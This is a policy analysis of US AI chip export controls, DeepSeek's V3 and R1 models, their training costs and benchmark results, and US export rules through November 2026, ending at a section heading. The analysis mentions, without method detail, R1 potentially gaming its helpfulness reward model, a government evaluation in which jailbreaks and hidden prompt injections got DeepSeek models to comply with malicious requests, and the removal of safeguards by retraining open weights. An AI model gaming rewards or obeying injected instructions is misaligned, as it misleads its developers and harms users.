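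The controls are hard to judge on this evidence because their effects are delayed. A data-centre chip remains useful for several years, so Chinese developers were still training models in 2024 on chips bought legally before October 2023. American companies, meanwhile, were only starting to receive Nvidia's next generation, the B200, which has a TPP of about 36,000, or 15 times that of the H20. By contrast, the A800 that China could buy in 2022 had the same TPP as the A100. If the 2023 rule was going to widen the gap between American and Chinese AI, most of the effect was still to come when DeepSeek released R1.

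## What DeepSeek-R1 showed and what it did not

DeepSeek started in May 2023 as an offshoot of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that already used large AI systems to trade. In December 2024 it released V3, a general language model, and on 20 January 2025 it released R1, which it made by training V3's base version to reason. It published a detailed technical paper on each model, so outsiders could study how it had built such capable models with the chips available to it under US export controls, but they could not verify most of its cost figures.

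### How V3 saved computation

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, chips that Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each word piece. In this design, called a *mixture of experts*, much of the network consists of small sub-networks, or experts. For each word piece, the model runs only the shared experts and eight others picked by a routing step.

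The common estimate of six operations per parameter per word piece gives V3's training compute:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion word pieces ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

The model's training compute is below the thresholds in both the EU and US rules. A model of the same size that used all its parameters for every token would have needed about 18 times as much.

If the routing step keeps picking the same few experts, the chips that hold them fall behind while other chips wait. Developers usually train the model to spread the work evenly, but pushing too hard for balance makes the model worse. DeepSeek mostly avoided this trade-off by adjusting the routing directly. After each training step, it slightly lowered the selection scores of overloaded experts and raised those of underused ones.

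The second saving came from doing most of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles the speed. 8-bit numbers cover a narrow range, so one unusually large value can ruin the precision of all the values that share its scale. DeepSeek therefore gave each small group of values its own scale. It also regularly moved running totals into a more precise format. In trials on two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25% of the error in a 16-bit run.

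The third saving was in communication between chips. V3's experts were spread over many servers, so the chips would otherwise have spent about as long exchanging data as calculating. DeepSeek's engineers wrote a schedule, DualPipe, that lets a chip calculate with one batch of data while it exchanges another. They also limited each word piece to experts on at most four servers. Together these steps removed nearly all the waiting.

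DualPipe was only partly an answer to the October 2022 export rule, which tried to hold back Chinese developers by limiting how fast their chips could exchange data. The rule had slowed the links between chips inside a server, but these still ran at 160 GB/s in practice, while the network between DeepSeek's servers ran at 50 GB/s. That slower network would have been a problem for H100s too.

Much of V3's design was already known. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) traces mixtures of experts through a 2020 Google translation model and a January 2024 Mistral model. It concludes that V3's architecture was not a sudden breakthrough, though it notes that this is easier to see in hindsight.

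### How reinforcement learning turned V3 into R1

DeepSeek first made an experimental model, R1-Zero, by training V3's base model on questions in mathematics, coding and logic that a program could mark (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). The model wrote 16 answers to each question. The program rewarded a correct final answer, and gave a further reward if the model had kept its reasoning separate from the answer. Training at this stage did not include worked solutions or grades for individual reasoning steps.

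The training method, *group relative policy optimization*, compares each answer with the others to the same question:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose four of the 16 answers are correct, and a correct answer earns 1 while a wrong one earns 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training then makes text like the four correct answers more likely and text like the other 12 less likely, with limits on how much the model can change at once. If all 16 answers earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from the comparison, so it needs questions that it answers correctly only some of the time.

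An older method trains a second network, usually about as large as the model being trained, to predict how much reward an answer will earn. DeepSeek instead used the average reward for a group of answers to the same question, which saved memory and computation.

R1-Zero's score on the AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its answers grew longer, and it increasingly checked its own work and tried other approaches. The base model, V3, probably supplied much of this ability. DeepSeek notes that V3 had been trained on a large amount of mathematical text and code, so it could already produce plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning could pick out the good ones.

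R1-Zero was hard to read, sometimes mixed English with Chinese and wrote poorly on general subjects. To make R1, DeepSeek went back to the base model and added several steps:

1. It trained the model on a few thousand readable examples of reasoning.
2. It ran reinforcement learning with an extra reward for staying in one language.
3. It collected about 800,000 examples of reasoning and general writing, including good answers selected from the model's own output, and trained on those.
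4. It ran a second round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

In the last stage of training, a second model scored R1's answers for helpfulness. R1 could learn to raise its scores without giving better answers, so DeepSeek used these scores as rewards only in the final 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the result, which is why R1 improved much more in mathematics than in everyday software engineering.

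### R1 beside o1

The table gives DeepSeek's comparison with the December 2024 version of OpenAI's o1. Higher is better.

| Test | V3 | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 39.2% | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| Codeforces (competitive programming, share of human entrants beaten) | 58.7% | 96.3% | 96.6% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59.1% | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 42.0% | 49.2% | 48.9% |
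| Aider-Polyglot (code editing in several languages) | 49.6% | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 24.9% | 30.1% | 47.0% |

R1 matched o1 in mathematics and competitive programming but did worse in science, code editing and factual knowledge. The difference of 0.6 percentage points on the AIME means little, because that year's two papers had 30 questions in total, which makes the difference less than a fifth of a question.

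DeepSeek ran the tests on its own models but took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports, because o1 was hard to access from mainland China. DeepSeek also acknowledges that its filters could not catch reworded test questions in V3's training text. A more independent sign of quality came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. On 24 January, R1 tied for first place in its style-adjusted ranking with o1 and a Google model.

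OpenAI had shown the first version of o1 in September 2024, so DeepSeek took about four months to publish something comparable. But American developers had more advanced models than the ones they had released. OpenAI had already announced o1's successor, o3, in December.

### What the $5.6 million covered

Most news reports on R1 repeated a cost figure that belonged to V3. DeepSeek calculated it by multiplying the time its chips had worked by an assumed rent:

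2.788 million H800 hours × $2 per hour = $5.576 million

DeepSeek measured the GPU hours but assumed the hourly price. At $4 an hour, the same training run would have cost $11.2 million. DeepSeek said in the report that its cost estimate excluded earlier research and smaller experiments on the model's design and data. The estimate also left out salaries and the cost of buying chips. At an assumed $30,000 each, 2,048 H800s would cost about $61 million, not including the cost of building a data centre for them.

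The cost of turning V3 into R1 was not public in January 2025. DeepSeek disclosed it that September, when *Nature* published a revised version of the R1 paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). The training used 147,000 H800 hours, or $294,000 at the same rental rate. This total covers R1-Zero, R1 and preparing the training examples, but not V3 itself or the trial runs on a smaller model. Adding it to the V3 figure gives about $5.9 million for the final runs of both models.

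Outside estimates of the company's total spending were much higher. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated at the end of January that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, including H800s and H20s, and had spent around $1.6 billion on servers. DeepSeek has not confirmed this, and the estimate covers everything the two companies did with the chips, so it doesn't refute the $5.6 million figure for the final training run. A company that already had DeepSeek's staff, software and chips could repeat that run for a few million dollars, but a government that wanted to know what it takes to build a company like DeepSeek needed the larger estimate.

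V3 needed roughly an eleventh of the GPU hours used for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, which Meta reported in July 2024 as about 30.8 million H100 hours. That is a large saving, and comparing the two models is fairer than comparing V3's final run with the entire AI budgets of American companies, as many people did.

### How the news reached officials

The V3 report, including the $5.6 million figure, had been public for a month before DeepSeek became front-page news. Some Chinese leaders evidently knew of the company before most American leaders did. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, attended a meeting that Premier Li Qiang held with experts and business leaders on the day R1 came out.

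By 26 January, DeepSeek's free app was first on Apple's US list of most downloaded apps, just ahead of ChatGPT. On 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell 17%, wiping out almost $600 billion of its market value, and the Nasdaq index fell more than 3%. The investor Marc Andreessen had called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957.

That day Trump told House Republicans that DeepSeek should be a "wake-up call" for American industry, and added that cheaper methods could be a good thing. On 28 January David Sacks, his AI adviser, said on television that there was substantial evidence that DeepSeek had learned from OpenAI's models. The next day Howard Lutnick, Trump's nominee for commerce secretary, told senators that the company had got around the export controls and stolen American technology.

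These officials had settled on explanations within nine days of R1's release. No American rule required Chinese developers to report anything, so apart from any secret intelligence, the officials had to rely mostly on public releases and rumours. The share price was a particularly poor measure of China's progress because it reflected investors' fear that developers would buy fewer chips, when the same news could mean that they would buy more. *DeepSeek’s Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025), from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, compares the situation to a car that goes ten times further on the same fuel, which would make large oil reserves more valuable.

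### Do developers still need so many chips?

The lead assumption rests on the premise that developers need large numbers of the best chips to build the best AI. The cost of reaching a given level of ability had been falling quickly for years before V3 and R1, and several analysts argued that, given this trend, some developer could be expected to do what DeepSeek did at about that time. The two models may therefore be weaker evidence against the premise than they first seem.

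RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), by Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim, gives figures that make it possible to check this. Better algorithms halve the computing power needed for the same result about every eight months, and the performance that a dollar buys in hardware doubles about every two years. V3 came out 28 months after OpenAI finished training GPT-4. Over that time, the two trends together would cut the cost of an equally good model about 25-fold:

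2^(28/8) × 2^(28/24) ≈ 11.3 × 2.2 ≈ 25

Sam Altman has said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train, so the trend implies a cost of at least $4 million for a comparable model. DeepSeek reported $5.6 million for V3, which is generally better than the original GPT-4. This estimate is rough because Altman may have counted more than one training run, and the Foundation for American Innovation cites a range of 5 to 14 months for the algorithmic trend. Still, the trend could account for the reported cost without a revolution in efficiency or a lie by DeepSeek.

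Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar argument in an essay that January. He judged that V3 performed close to American models seven to ten months older and cost much less, though the cost difference was far smaller than the ratios people were quoting. Amodei's company competes with DeepSeek and he supports export controls, so he had reasons to play down its achievement.

Dean Ball, then a researcher at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, thought R1's reasoning ability should not have surprised anyone either. Ball (2025), in *What DeepSeek r1 Means—and What It Doesn’t*, argues that OpenAI's breakthrough with o1 was probably a fairly simple algorithm that good researchers elsewhere could also find, and that discovery "can be neither export controlled nor monopolized". But he also reports that many observers had assumed OpenAI was years ahead of foreign competitors.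 So even if R1's cost was on trend, its release may have contradicted what people believed about how long a Chinese company would need to catch up.

R1 shows that a skilled follower can reach the level of a recent American model with a few thousand good chips, but not that a developer can take the lead that way. American companies could read DeepSeek's papers and use the same methods on far more chips. Lin and Heim add that a company needs computing power for the experiments that precede a successful training run, and then for serving its customers. Serving customers takes more computing power with reasoning models.

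Ball goes further, arguing that the controls were never likely to stop one Chinese company from building one good model. He thinks their proper aim is to deny China the computing power to serve AI to millions of people, since that is where the economic and military benefits come from. This aim is sensible, but it is a narrower defence of the controls than the government's. By 2023 the government's case rested partly on the danger of individual frontier models, and the controls can't do much about that danger if a few thousand chips are enough to build such a model.

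### Late rules, leaks and smuggled chips

The second premise is that China can neither make advanced chips nor get them from abroad. The claim that it can't make them held up fairly well. DeepSeek used Nvidia chips for V3, and RAND describes Huawei's Ascend 910B as only 1.2 times as powerful as its predecessor, while leading companies were tripling performance between generations. But China's position was improving. *Silent Saboteurs*, by Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows the Chinese economy, cites a *Financial Times* report that SMIC had raised the usable share of Huawei's AI chips from 20% to 40% in a year.

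Export controls did not stop DeepSeek from buying the chips that mattered. It bought a cluster of 10,000 A100s before the first controls took effect, and the H800 was legal until the Bureau of Industry and Security revised its rule. Lin and Heim conclude that V3 revealed gaps in the early rules but does not show that chip controls can't work. They think DeepSeek would have struggled if it had been limited to the H20 from the start.

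Judging by DeepSeek's own numbers, stricter rules in 2022 would have made V3 slower and more expensive to train, but a well-funded company could probably still have done it. The main part of V3's training took 2.664 million chip hours, or about 54 days on 2,048 H800s. On the same number of H20s, with computing power 6.7 times lower, it would have taken about a year. DeepSeek could also have kept to the original schedule with about 13,700 H20s, a small fraction of the million or so that SemiAnalysis expected Nvidia to sell in China in 2024. Stricter rules would have done more harm to the research before the final run, when engineers train many models they then discard.

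Some American officials believe that DeepSeek also had chips that export controls barred it from receiving. In June 2025 a senior official told Reuters that the company had access to large volumes of H100s and had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to evade the controls. The official offered no public evidence, and Nvidia replied that, as far as it could tell, DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. If the claim is true, it suggests that enforcement was weak and strengthens the view that DeepSeek needed good chips. Even so, 2,048 H800s would have been enough for V3's reported training run.

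### Did the controls backfire?

Critics of the controls drew a bolder conclusion, that the controls gave the United States a short advantage and China a lasting one. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argues that scarcity made Chinese engineers more inventive. American companies could solve a problem by adding chips, so they had less reason to use each chip well. Chinese companies could not, so they developed more efficient methods. The paper predicts that China will eventually make its own advanced chips and will then have both plenty of computing power and the habit of using it efficiently.

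V3's technical report gives this argument some support. DeepSeek's engineers programmed the H800 at an unusually low level and set aside part of each chip to manage communication. Few teams would do such laborious work if they could order more hardware. The Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the controls, accepts that necessity drove some of DeepSeek's inventions.

Lin and Heim give three replies:

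- American developers also work to cut costs, and several had released small, efficient models.
- Scarcity limits the experiments through which researchers discover better methods.
- If having less computing power produced better AI, poorly equipped start-ups would lead the field.

The third reply is slightly unfair, because Brookings claims only that scarcity changes what engineers work on. The second is stronger, because Liang complained in 2024 that the chip embargo was DeepSeek's main problem, and he was in a good position to know how it affected the company.

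DeepSeek also published its methods, which American companies could copy within weeks, so any efficiency the controls forced on China did not remain a Chinese advantage. Critics would need evidence that DeepSeek would have built worse models with more chips to show that the controls backfired overall, and nobody has produced any.

### Open weights and Rhodium's five assumptions

Rhodium Group thought the debate over chips missed R1's most important effect. DeepSeek was the first company to release a model comparable to o1 that anybody could download, and it explained how it had trained the model. It also used R1's answers to train smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families, some of which run on a good laptop. Developers who used the full R1 over the internet paid about 4% of what OpenAI charged for o1, although RAND cautions that DeepSeek may have been earning very little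 at that price.

Rhodium Group listed five assumptions behind US policy in early 2025. The left column paraphrases them, and the right column describes how R1 bears on each one.

| Assumption | What R1 adds |
|---|---|
| Chip controls will throttle China's own chip production and widen the US lead in hardware | Little, because DeepSeek trained on Nvidia chips |
| Controls can confine Chinese AI competition to China | Strong contrary evidence, because people anywhere can download the weights |
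| The US can use its dominance in chips, cloud services and models to make other countries dependent on it | Some contrary evidence: other countries gained a free model, but still need chips to run it |
| The US can protect its companies' investments in new models from rivals who free-ride on them | Strong contrary evidence, because a comparable free model appeared in about four months |
| Energy demand will grow in line with AI demand | Unclear: each answer may need less energy, but cheaper answers encourage use |

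This reading explains why R1 was awkward for the week-old AI Diffusion Framework, whose licence rules for model weights did not cover it. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, reports that downloads of DeepSeek models on model-sharing platforms had risen nearly 1,000% since January. Downloads are a better measure of interest than of use, because one developer may download a model many times and never build anything with it.

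The fourth assumption also covers *distillation*, which means training one model on another's answers. This lets a developer copy part of a rival's ability at much lower cost. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025), media reports in January 2025 suggested that OpenAI's researchers thought DeepSeek had trained R1 this way. Ball thought it very likely that DeepSeek had used distillation for V3, because V3's answers often identified it as an OpenAI model.

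DeepSeek says that it trained V3's base model on ordinary web pages and e-books, and that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. V3 could have learned to misidentify itself from those pages, so the mistake is weak evidence of deliberate copying. DeepSeek also probably couldn't have copied o1's reasoning directly, because OpenAI hid the full reasoning from users. But outsiders can't inspect DeepSeek's training data, and the accusations have continued. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers for training.

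If the distillation accusations are true, some of China's progress depends on American models, and Chinese developers might find it harder to overtake those models than to follow them. Chip controls don't prevent distillation, because a developer needs only an account to query a public chatbot.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

The third premise is that chips outside China keep improving, so China falls further behind in AI. R1 came too early to test this. Officials at the bureau expected the controls to have a clearer effect once Nvidia's new Blackwell chips were in wide use, according to Rhodium Group.

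The US government published its first detailed comparison of DeepSeek and American models in September 2025. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, NIST's testing office, tested R1 and two later DeepSeek models against four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark and solved over 20% more software engineering and cybersecurity tasks. An American model about as capable as DeepSeek's best cost 35% less to use on average.

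The testers also found that DeepSeek's models were easier to misuse. When the testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, the most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. AI agents built on that DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as agents built on the American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in the material they were working with. DeepSeek had warned in its paper that people could manipulate R1 into giving dangerous answers, and could remove its safeguards by training the downloaded weights further.

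Lutnick, by then commerce secretary, announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". His department had produced the evaluation under a presidential plan to promote American AI, so his summary calls for some caution. The measurements look more trustworthy, partly because the same office later published a result that was less favorable to the government.

That result came in May 2026, in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026). DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper to use than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. It was also the most capable Chinese model the office had tested, and performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own choice of tests had put V4 Pro only about two months behind. The difference was largest on tests that DeepSeek had not reported:

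| Test | GPT-5.5 (best US model tested) | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 100% | 97% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 96% | 90% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, restricted access) | 79% | 46% |
| PortBench (software engineering, not public) | 78% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cybersecurity) | 71% | 32% |

A developer can train a model towards a public test, even unintentionally, which may explain why V4 Pro did best on familiar mathematics and science questions. Officials who judged V4 Pro by DeepSeek's own report would have greatly underestimated the American lead.

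Eight months is a real lead, but it is much shorter than the two or three years Eric Schmidt had estimated in May 2024. It falls within Amodei's estimate of seven to ten months for V3. Those two figures come from different methods, so they are only loosely comparable, but they give no sign that the lead in months had grown by the spring of 2026.

A constant gap in months can mean a growing gap in ability if progress speeds up. The testing office rates models on a scale where each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12 times as high. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

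None of these measurements separates the effect of the chip controls from other American advantages, such as larger budgets and an earlier start. The lag also matters more to some users than to others. An army or a cyber-defence agency may need the best model available, while a company that wants to sort job applications may be content with one that is eight months old, costs little and runs on its own computers.

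## US policy after DeepSeek-R1

The Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1 on the day Donald Trump returned to office, so his administration had to decide what the model meant for chip exports. Over the next 22 months it tightened export controls on chips twice and loosened them three times. Members of Congress and AI companies that wanted strict controls argued that DeepSeek still depended on Nvidia chips. Nvidia and some White House advisers cited DeepSeek as evidence that the controls had not kept China far behind.

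| Date | Decision | Controls | Reason officials gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Licence requirement for the H20 | Tighter | The chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer |
| May 2025 | No enforcement of the AI Diffusion Framework | Looser | It burdened American companies and damaged relations with other countries |
| July and August 2025 | H20 sales allowed again, with 15% of revenue going to the government | Looser | Chinese developers should keep using American technology |
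| December 2025 and January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for the H200 | Looser | Sales would support American jobs and leadership in AI |
| November 2026 | Licence requirement for data centres that rent chips to Chinese companies, and formal repeal of the Framework | Tighter | Chinese companies were renting chips that they could not buy |

### The H20 licence and the end of the Framework

Within two weeks of R1's release, the Republican and Democratic leaders of the House committee on competition with China cited DeepSeek in asking the White House to consider restricting Nvidia's H20 chip. Anthropic also asked for H20 controls in March 2025, in its suggestions for the administration's AI plan. Anthropic said R1 had answered most of the company's test questions about biological weapons, even when the malicious intent was obvious.

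Nvidia had designed the H20 to fall just below the October 2023 export limits. On 9 April 2025 officials told the company that it now needed a licence to sell the chip to China, and on 14 April they said the requirement would last indefinitely. According to Nvidia's filing to investors, the government wanted to address the risk that the chips would be used in or diverted to a Chinese supercomputer. The requirement also covered any other Nvidia chip that matched the speed at which the H20 accesses memory or exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia warned that it could lose up to $5.5 billion on unsold stock and purchase commitments.

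Officials had thus restricted chips based on the two qualities that make them good at running reasoning models, which the 2023 test did not measure. But they did this through letters to individual companies, so the published test did not change.

A month later, on 13 May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Framework, Biden's worldwide licensing system for chips and model weights. BIS said the Framework would have stifled American innovation and downgraded dozens of countries to second-tier status. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that industry and allied governments had protested the Framework.

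The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), whose members stood to lose sales under the Framework, had argued in April that it was "poorly calibrated" and imposed quotas on mainstream products regardless of how buyers used them. This was somewhat overstated, because the Bureau of Industry and Security had included exceptions for approved buyers and small orders.

On the day it shelved the Framework, the bureau warned companies against using Huawei's AI chips anywhere in the world. It also told exporters to look closely at foreign data centres that might train models for Chinese companies, especially sites above 10 megawatts. This guidance on rented computing power did not become a licence requirement for another 18 months.

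### The return of the H20

Nvidia announced on 14 July 2025 that the US government had promised export licences for its H20 chip. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the next day that the United States was not selling China its three best chips, and that it wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted" to American technology. He also linked the decision to a trade deal for Chinese rare-earth magnets, so it reflected trade interests as well as a judgement about AI.

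Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had made the argument about dependence in May, when he told investors that America wins when models like DeepSeek's run best on American hardware. In his view, engineers who can't buy Nvidia chips will write their software for Huawei's, and other countries may then adopt Chinese chips along with Chinese models. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, estimated in June that Chinese models were three to six months behind American ones. If the lead was that short, he had reason to think that strict controls were shutting American companies out of a large market while gaining the US little time.

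Opponents replied that the H20 is faster than the H100 at some of the tasks involved in running models, and that Chinese developers were short of that kind of computing power. They also saw DeepSeek's complaints about the chip embargo as a reason to keep it.

Huang was right that moving away from Nvidia is difficult. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model on Huawei chips but went back to Nvidia's after persistent technical problems. That difficulty also shows how much the controls could slow DeepSeek down, which supports the case for them.

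In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from selling these chips in China. Trump said he had first asked for 20%. Lawyers questioned the arrangement because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the export control law forbids fees for licence applications. The deal also weakened the case that the April requirement had been about security, since a payment to the Treasury does not keep chips out of supercomputers.

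### The AI Action Plan

On 23 July 2025, between the two H20 announcements, the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which lists more than 90 recommended actions for federal agencies. The plan does not legally bind companies, but it set out how the administration meant to compete with Chinese developers.

The passage on open weights in America's AI Action Plan is the plan's closest thing to an answer to R1. The White House wrote that open models could become global standards in business and research, which gave them "geostrategic value", and that the country needed leading open models "founded on American values". The plan let developers decide whether to publish weights. The government would help start-ups and universities get computing power and encourage small businesses to adopt open models.

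Biden's officials had tried to guard the weights of advanced models, although the Framework exempted open ones. Trump's officials treated published weights as a way to win users abroad. Promoting American open models is a reasonable response to a free Chinese model, because a better free alternative might draw users away. But it does little about misuse, because anyone who downloads an American open model can remove its safeguards, just as they can with R1.

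The plan also directed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to study Chinese frontier models and publish evaluations of how closely they followed Communist Party positions. It separately called for assessments of foreign models' abilities and security flaws. These instructions led to the tests of DeepSeek's models in September 2025 and May 2026, which gave officials a source of information about Chinese AI that they had lacked in January 2025.

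The plan recommended tighter enforcement of chip export controls, within days of the White House agreeing to export more chips. It called for agencies to explore *location verification*, features that would let a seller or the government check which country a chip is in.

### The H200 and its conditions

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with 25% going to the United States. He wrote that this would protect national security, create jobs and keep America's lead in AI. The H200's processing score is about 15,800, the same as the H100's and 6.7 times the H20's.

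BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on 15 January. Until then, the bureau had presumed it would deny such applications. It would now judge each one individually if the chip had a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. AMD's MI325X, which the rule names as an example, has a TPP of 20,919, so the drafters probably set the TPP limit to fit chips they had already chosen.

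An applicant had to show that:

- American customers would not have to wait longer for their own orders;
- shipments of the product to China and Macau would not exceed half of those to customers in the United States;
- an independent American laboratory had tested samples of the chips;
- the buyer would screen its own customers and keep unauthorised users from reaching the chips remotely.

The second condition capped Nvidia's shipments of each chip to China at half its shipments to customers in the United States. If Nvidia had shipped 400,000 H200s to US customers, for example, it could ship up to 200,000 to China. Because the ratio applies to each chip separately, it doesn't measure how much computing power each country has in total. American companies also had newer chips that Nvidia could not sell to China at all.

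The rule applied only to exports from the United States, but Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan. The Vanguard USA (2026) reports that Nvidia had to ship the H200s through the United States, which let the government collect a 25% import tariff. Taxing imports avoids the constitutional objection to taxing exports.

The Commerce Department also discussed its proposed conditions with the companies that would have to follow them. The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026) describes a congressional summary of testimony by Tim Teter, Nvidia's top lawyer. According to the summary, the department shared the conditions with Nvidia in early 2026. Nvidia asked Alibaba, ByteDance and possibly others for edits, and Teter then explained the Chinese companies' position to American officials on a call. It is unclear whether the department adopted any of their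 changes.

### China refuses the chips

The plan to keep Chinese developers on American technology needed the Chinese government's cooperation. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 had hidden functions that could track the chip or shut it down. The regulator pointed to American lawmakers' calls for tracking features, an idea the Action Plan had taken up eight days earlier. Nvidia denied that the H20 had any such hidden functions. Officials then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip, and the Financial Times reported that Lutnick's remark about addiction had offended some of China's leaders. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter ending in October 2025.

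The pattern was less clear for the H200, a much better chip. The House Foreign Affairs Committee revealed that the administration had approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. Thousands were for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD, which are all on a Pentagon list of companies with alleged military ties. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s to China in its third fiscal quarter. But according to press reports cited by The Vanguard USA, about 600,000 H200s were stuck in Hong Kong in November because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports.

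Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attributed China's small number of H200 orders to its effort to build its own chip industry, which he thought was "probably many years behind" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). If he is right, China accepted slower progress to protect the market for Huawei and other domestic manufacturers.

On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company had stopped shipping H200s to China, without giving a reason. Administration officials who supported the sales had predicted how American companies and Chinese engineers would act if the chips were legal, but had paid less attention to how the Chinese government would act. The drafters of the 2022 export controls had similarly not accounted for Nvidia's response.

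### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies were meanwhile renting access abroad to better chips than the ones they were refusing. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips after the United States tightened its controls on China (National Law Review, 2026), and many of their new data centres rented computing power to Chinese customers. Some chips probably also went on to China illegally, but companies that could legally rent them had less need to smuggle them.

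The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that rented foreign data centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7% (The Business Times, *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit*, 2026). The estimate is uncertain because neither smugglers nor private data centres publish their numbers, but it suggests that renting mattered far more than smuggling.

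On 15 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting chips to get around limits on chip shipments. The announcement attributed the change to rapid advances in cloud computing and did not mention DeepSeek (BIS, 2026). It called AI "super intelligence", the administration's preferred term.

### The November 2026 rule

The bureau issued it as an *interim final rule*, which takes effect before the public has commented. It came into force on 19 November, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027. The rule has four main parts.

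**Data centres.** A company needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere outside the United States if it knows that the centre gives, or will give, certain customers access to more than 12 million TPP in total. These customers, or their parent companies, are headquartered in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. The embargoed countries include Russia, Iran and, most importantly, China.

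The bureau adds together all such customers' access at one data centre. It also adds up their access across *linked data centres*, separate sites whose computers share work as a single pool, so an operator can't avoid the rule by spreading one large system across several buildings. Data centres that only run commercial recommender systems, such as software that suggests products in an online shop, are exempt if the exporter reports the arrangement.

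An American company that wants to sell servers to a data centre in Japan, for example, has to find out who rents the centre's computers and who owns those renters. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the bureau presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. The seller must also consider indirect use. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the rule can apply when a customer from an unrestricted country uses the chips to train models for a Chinese company.

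If the Japanese centre passes the limit after the sale by taking on more Chinese customers, the bureau treats the change of use as a transfer that requires a licence, even though the chips have not moved. Centres already over the limit have 90 days, until about 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their intended use. The bureau considers the risk of diversion higher than normal in these countries. Recipients with American headquarters or an American parent company are exempt if the seller files monthly reports with details such as the product, quantity and parties. The law firm Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved parties, but most other law firms' summaries do not.

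The bureau extended the January 2025 foundry rule by narrowing the ways a foundry can show that a chip is not a restricted AI processor. For example, designers from the five countries generally need the bureau's approval or authorisation before a foundry can treat their most advanced chips as unrestricted. The change also affects companies in friendly countries. Holland & Knight expect immediate disruption for Israeli designers that the bureau has not approved.

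The government stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Framework in May 2025 but left it in the regulations. According to a second article in the National Law Review (2026), the bureau has now deleted provisions including the country tiers, the control on model weights and the special status for approved data centres. The bureau kept the worldwide reach of the rules on chips made abroad with American technology.

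The old Framework limited how many chips a country could receive, while the new rule is based mostly on who uses them. That makes it less irritating to countries such as Poland, which no longer face a quota, but enforcing it requires much better information. Customs officers can count chips in a crate, but only a data centre's operator knows how its computing power is divided among customers, and even the operator may not know who is behind those customers.

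### What 12 million TPP would have caught

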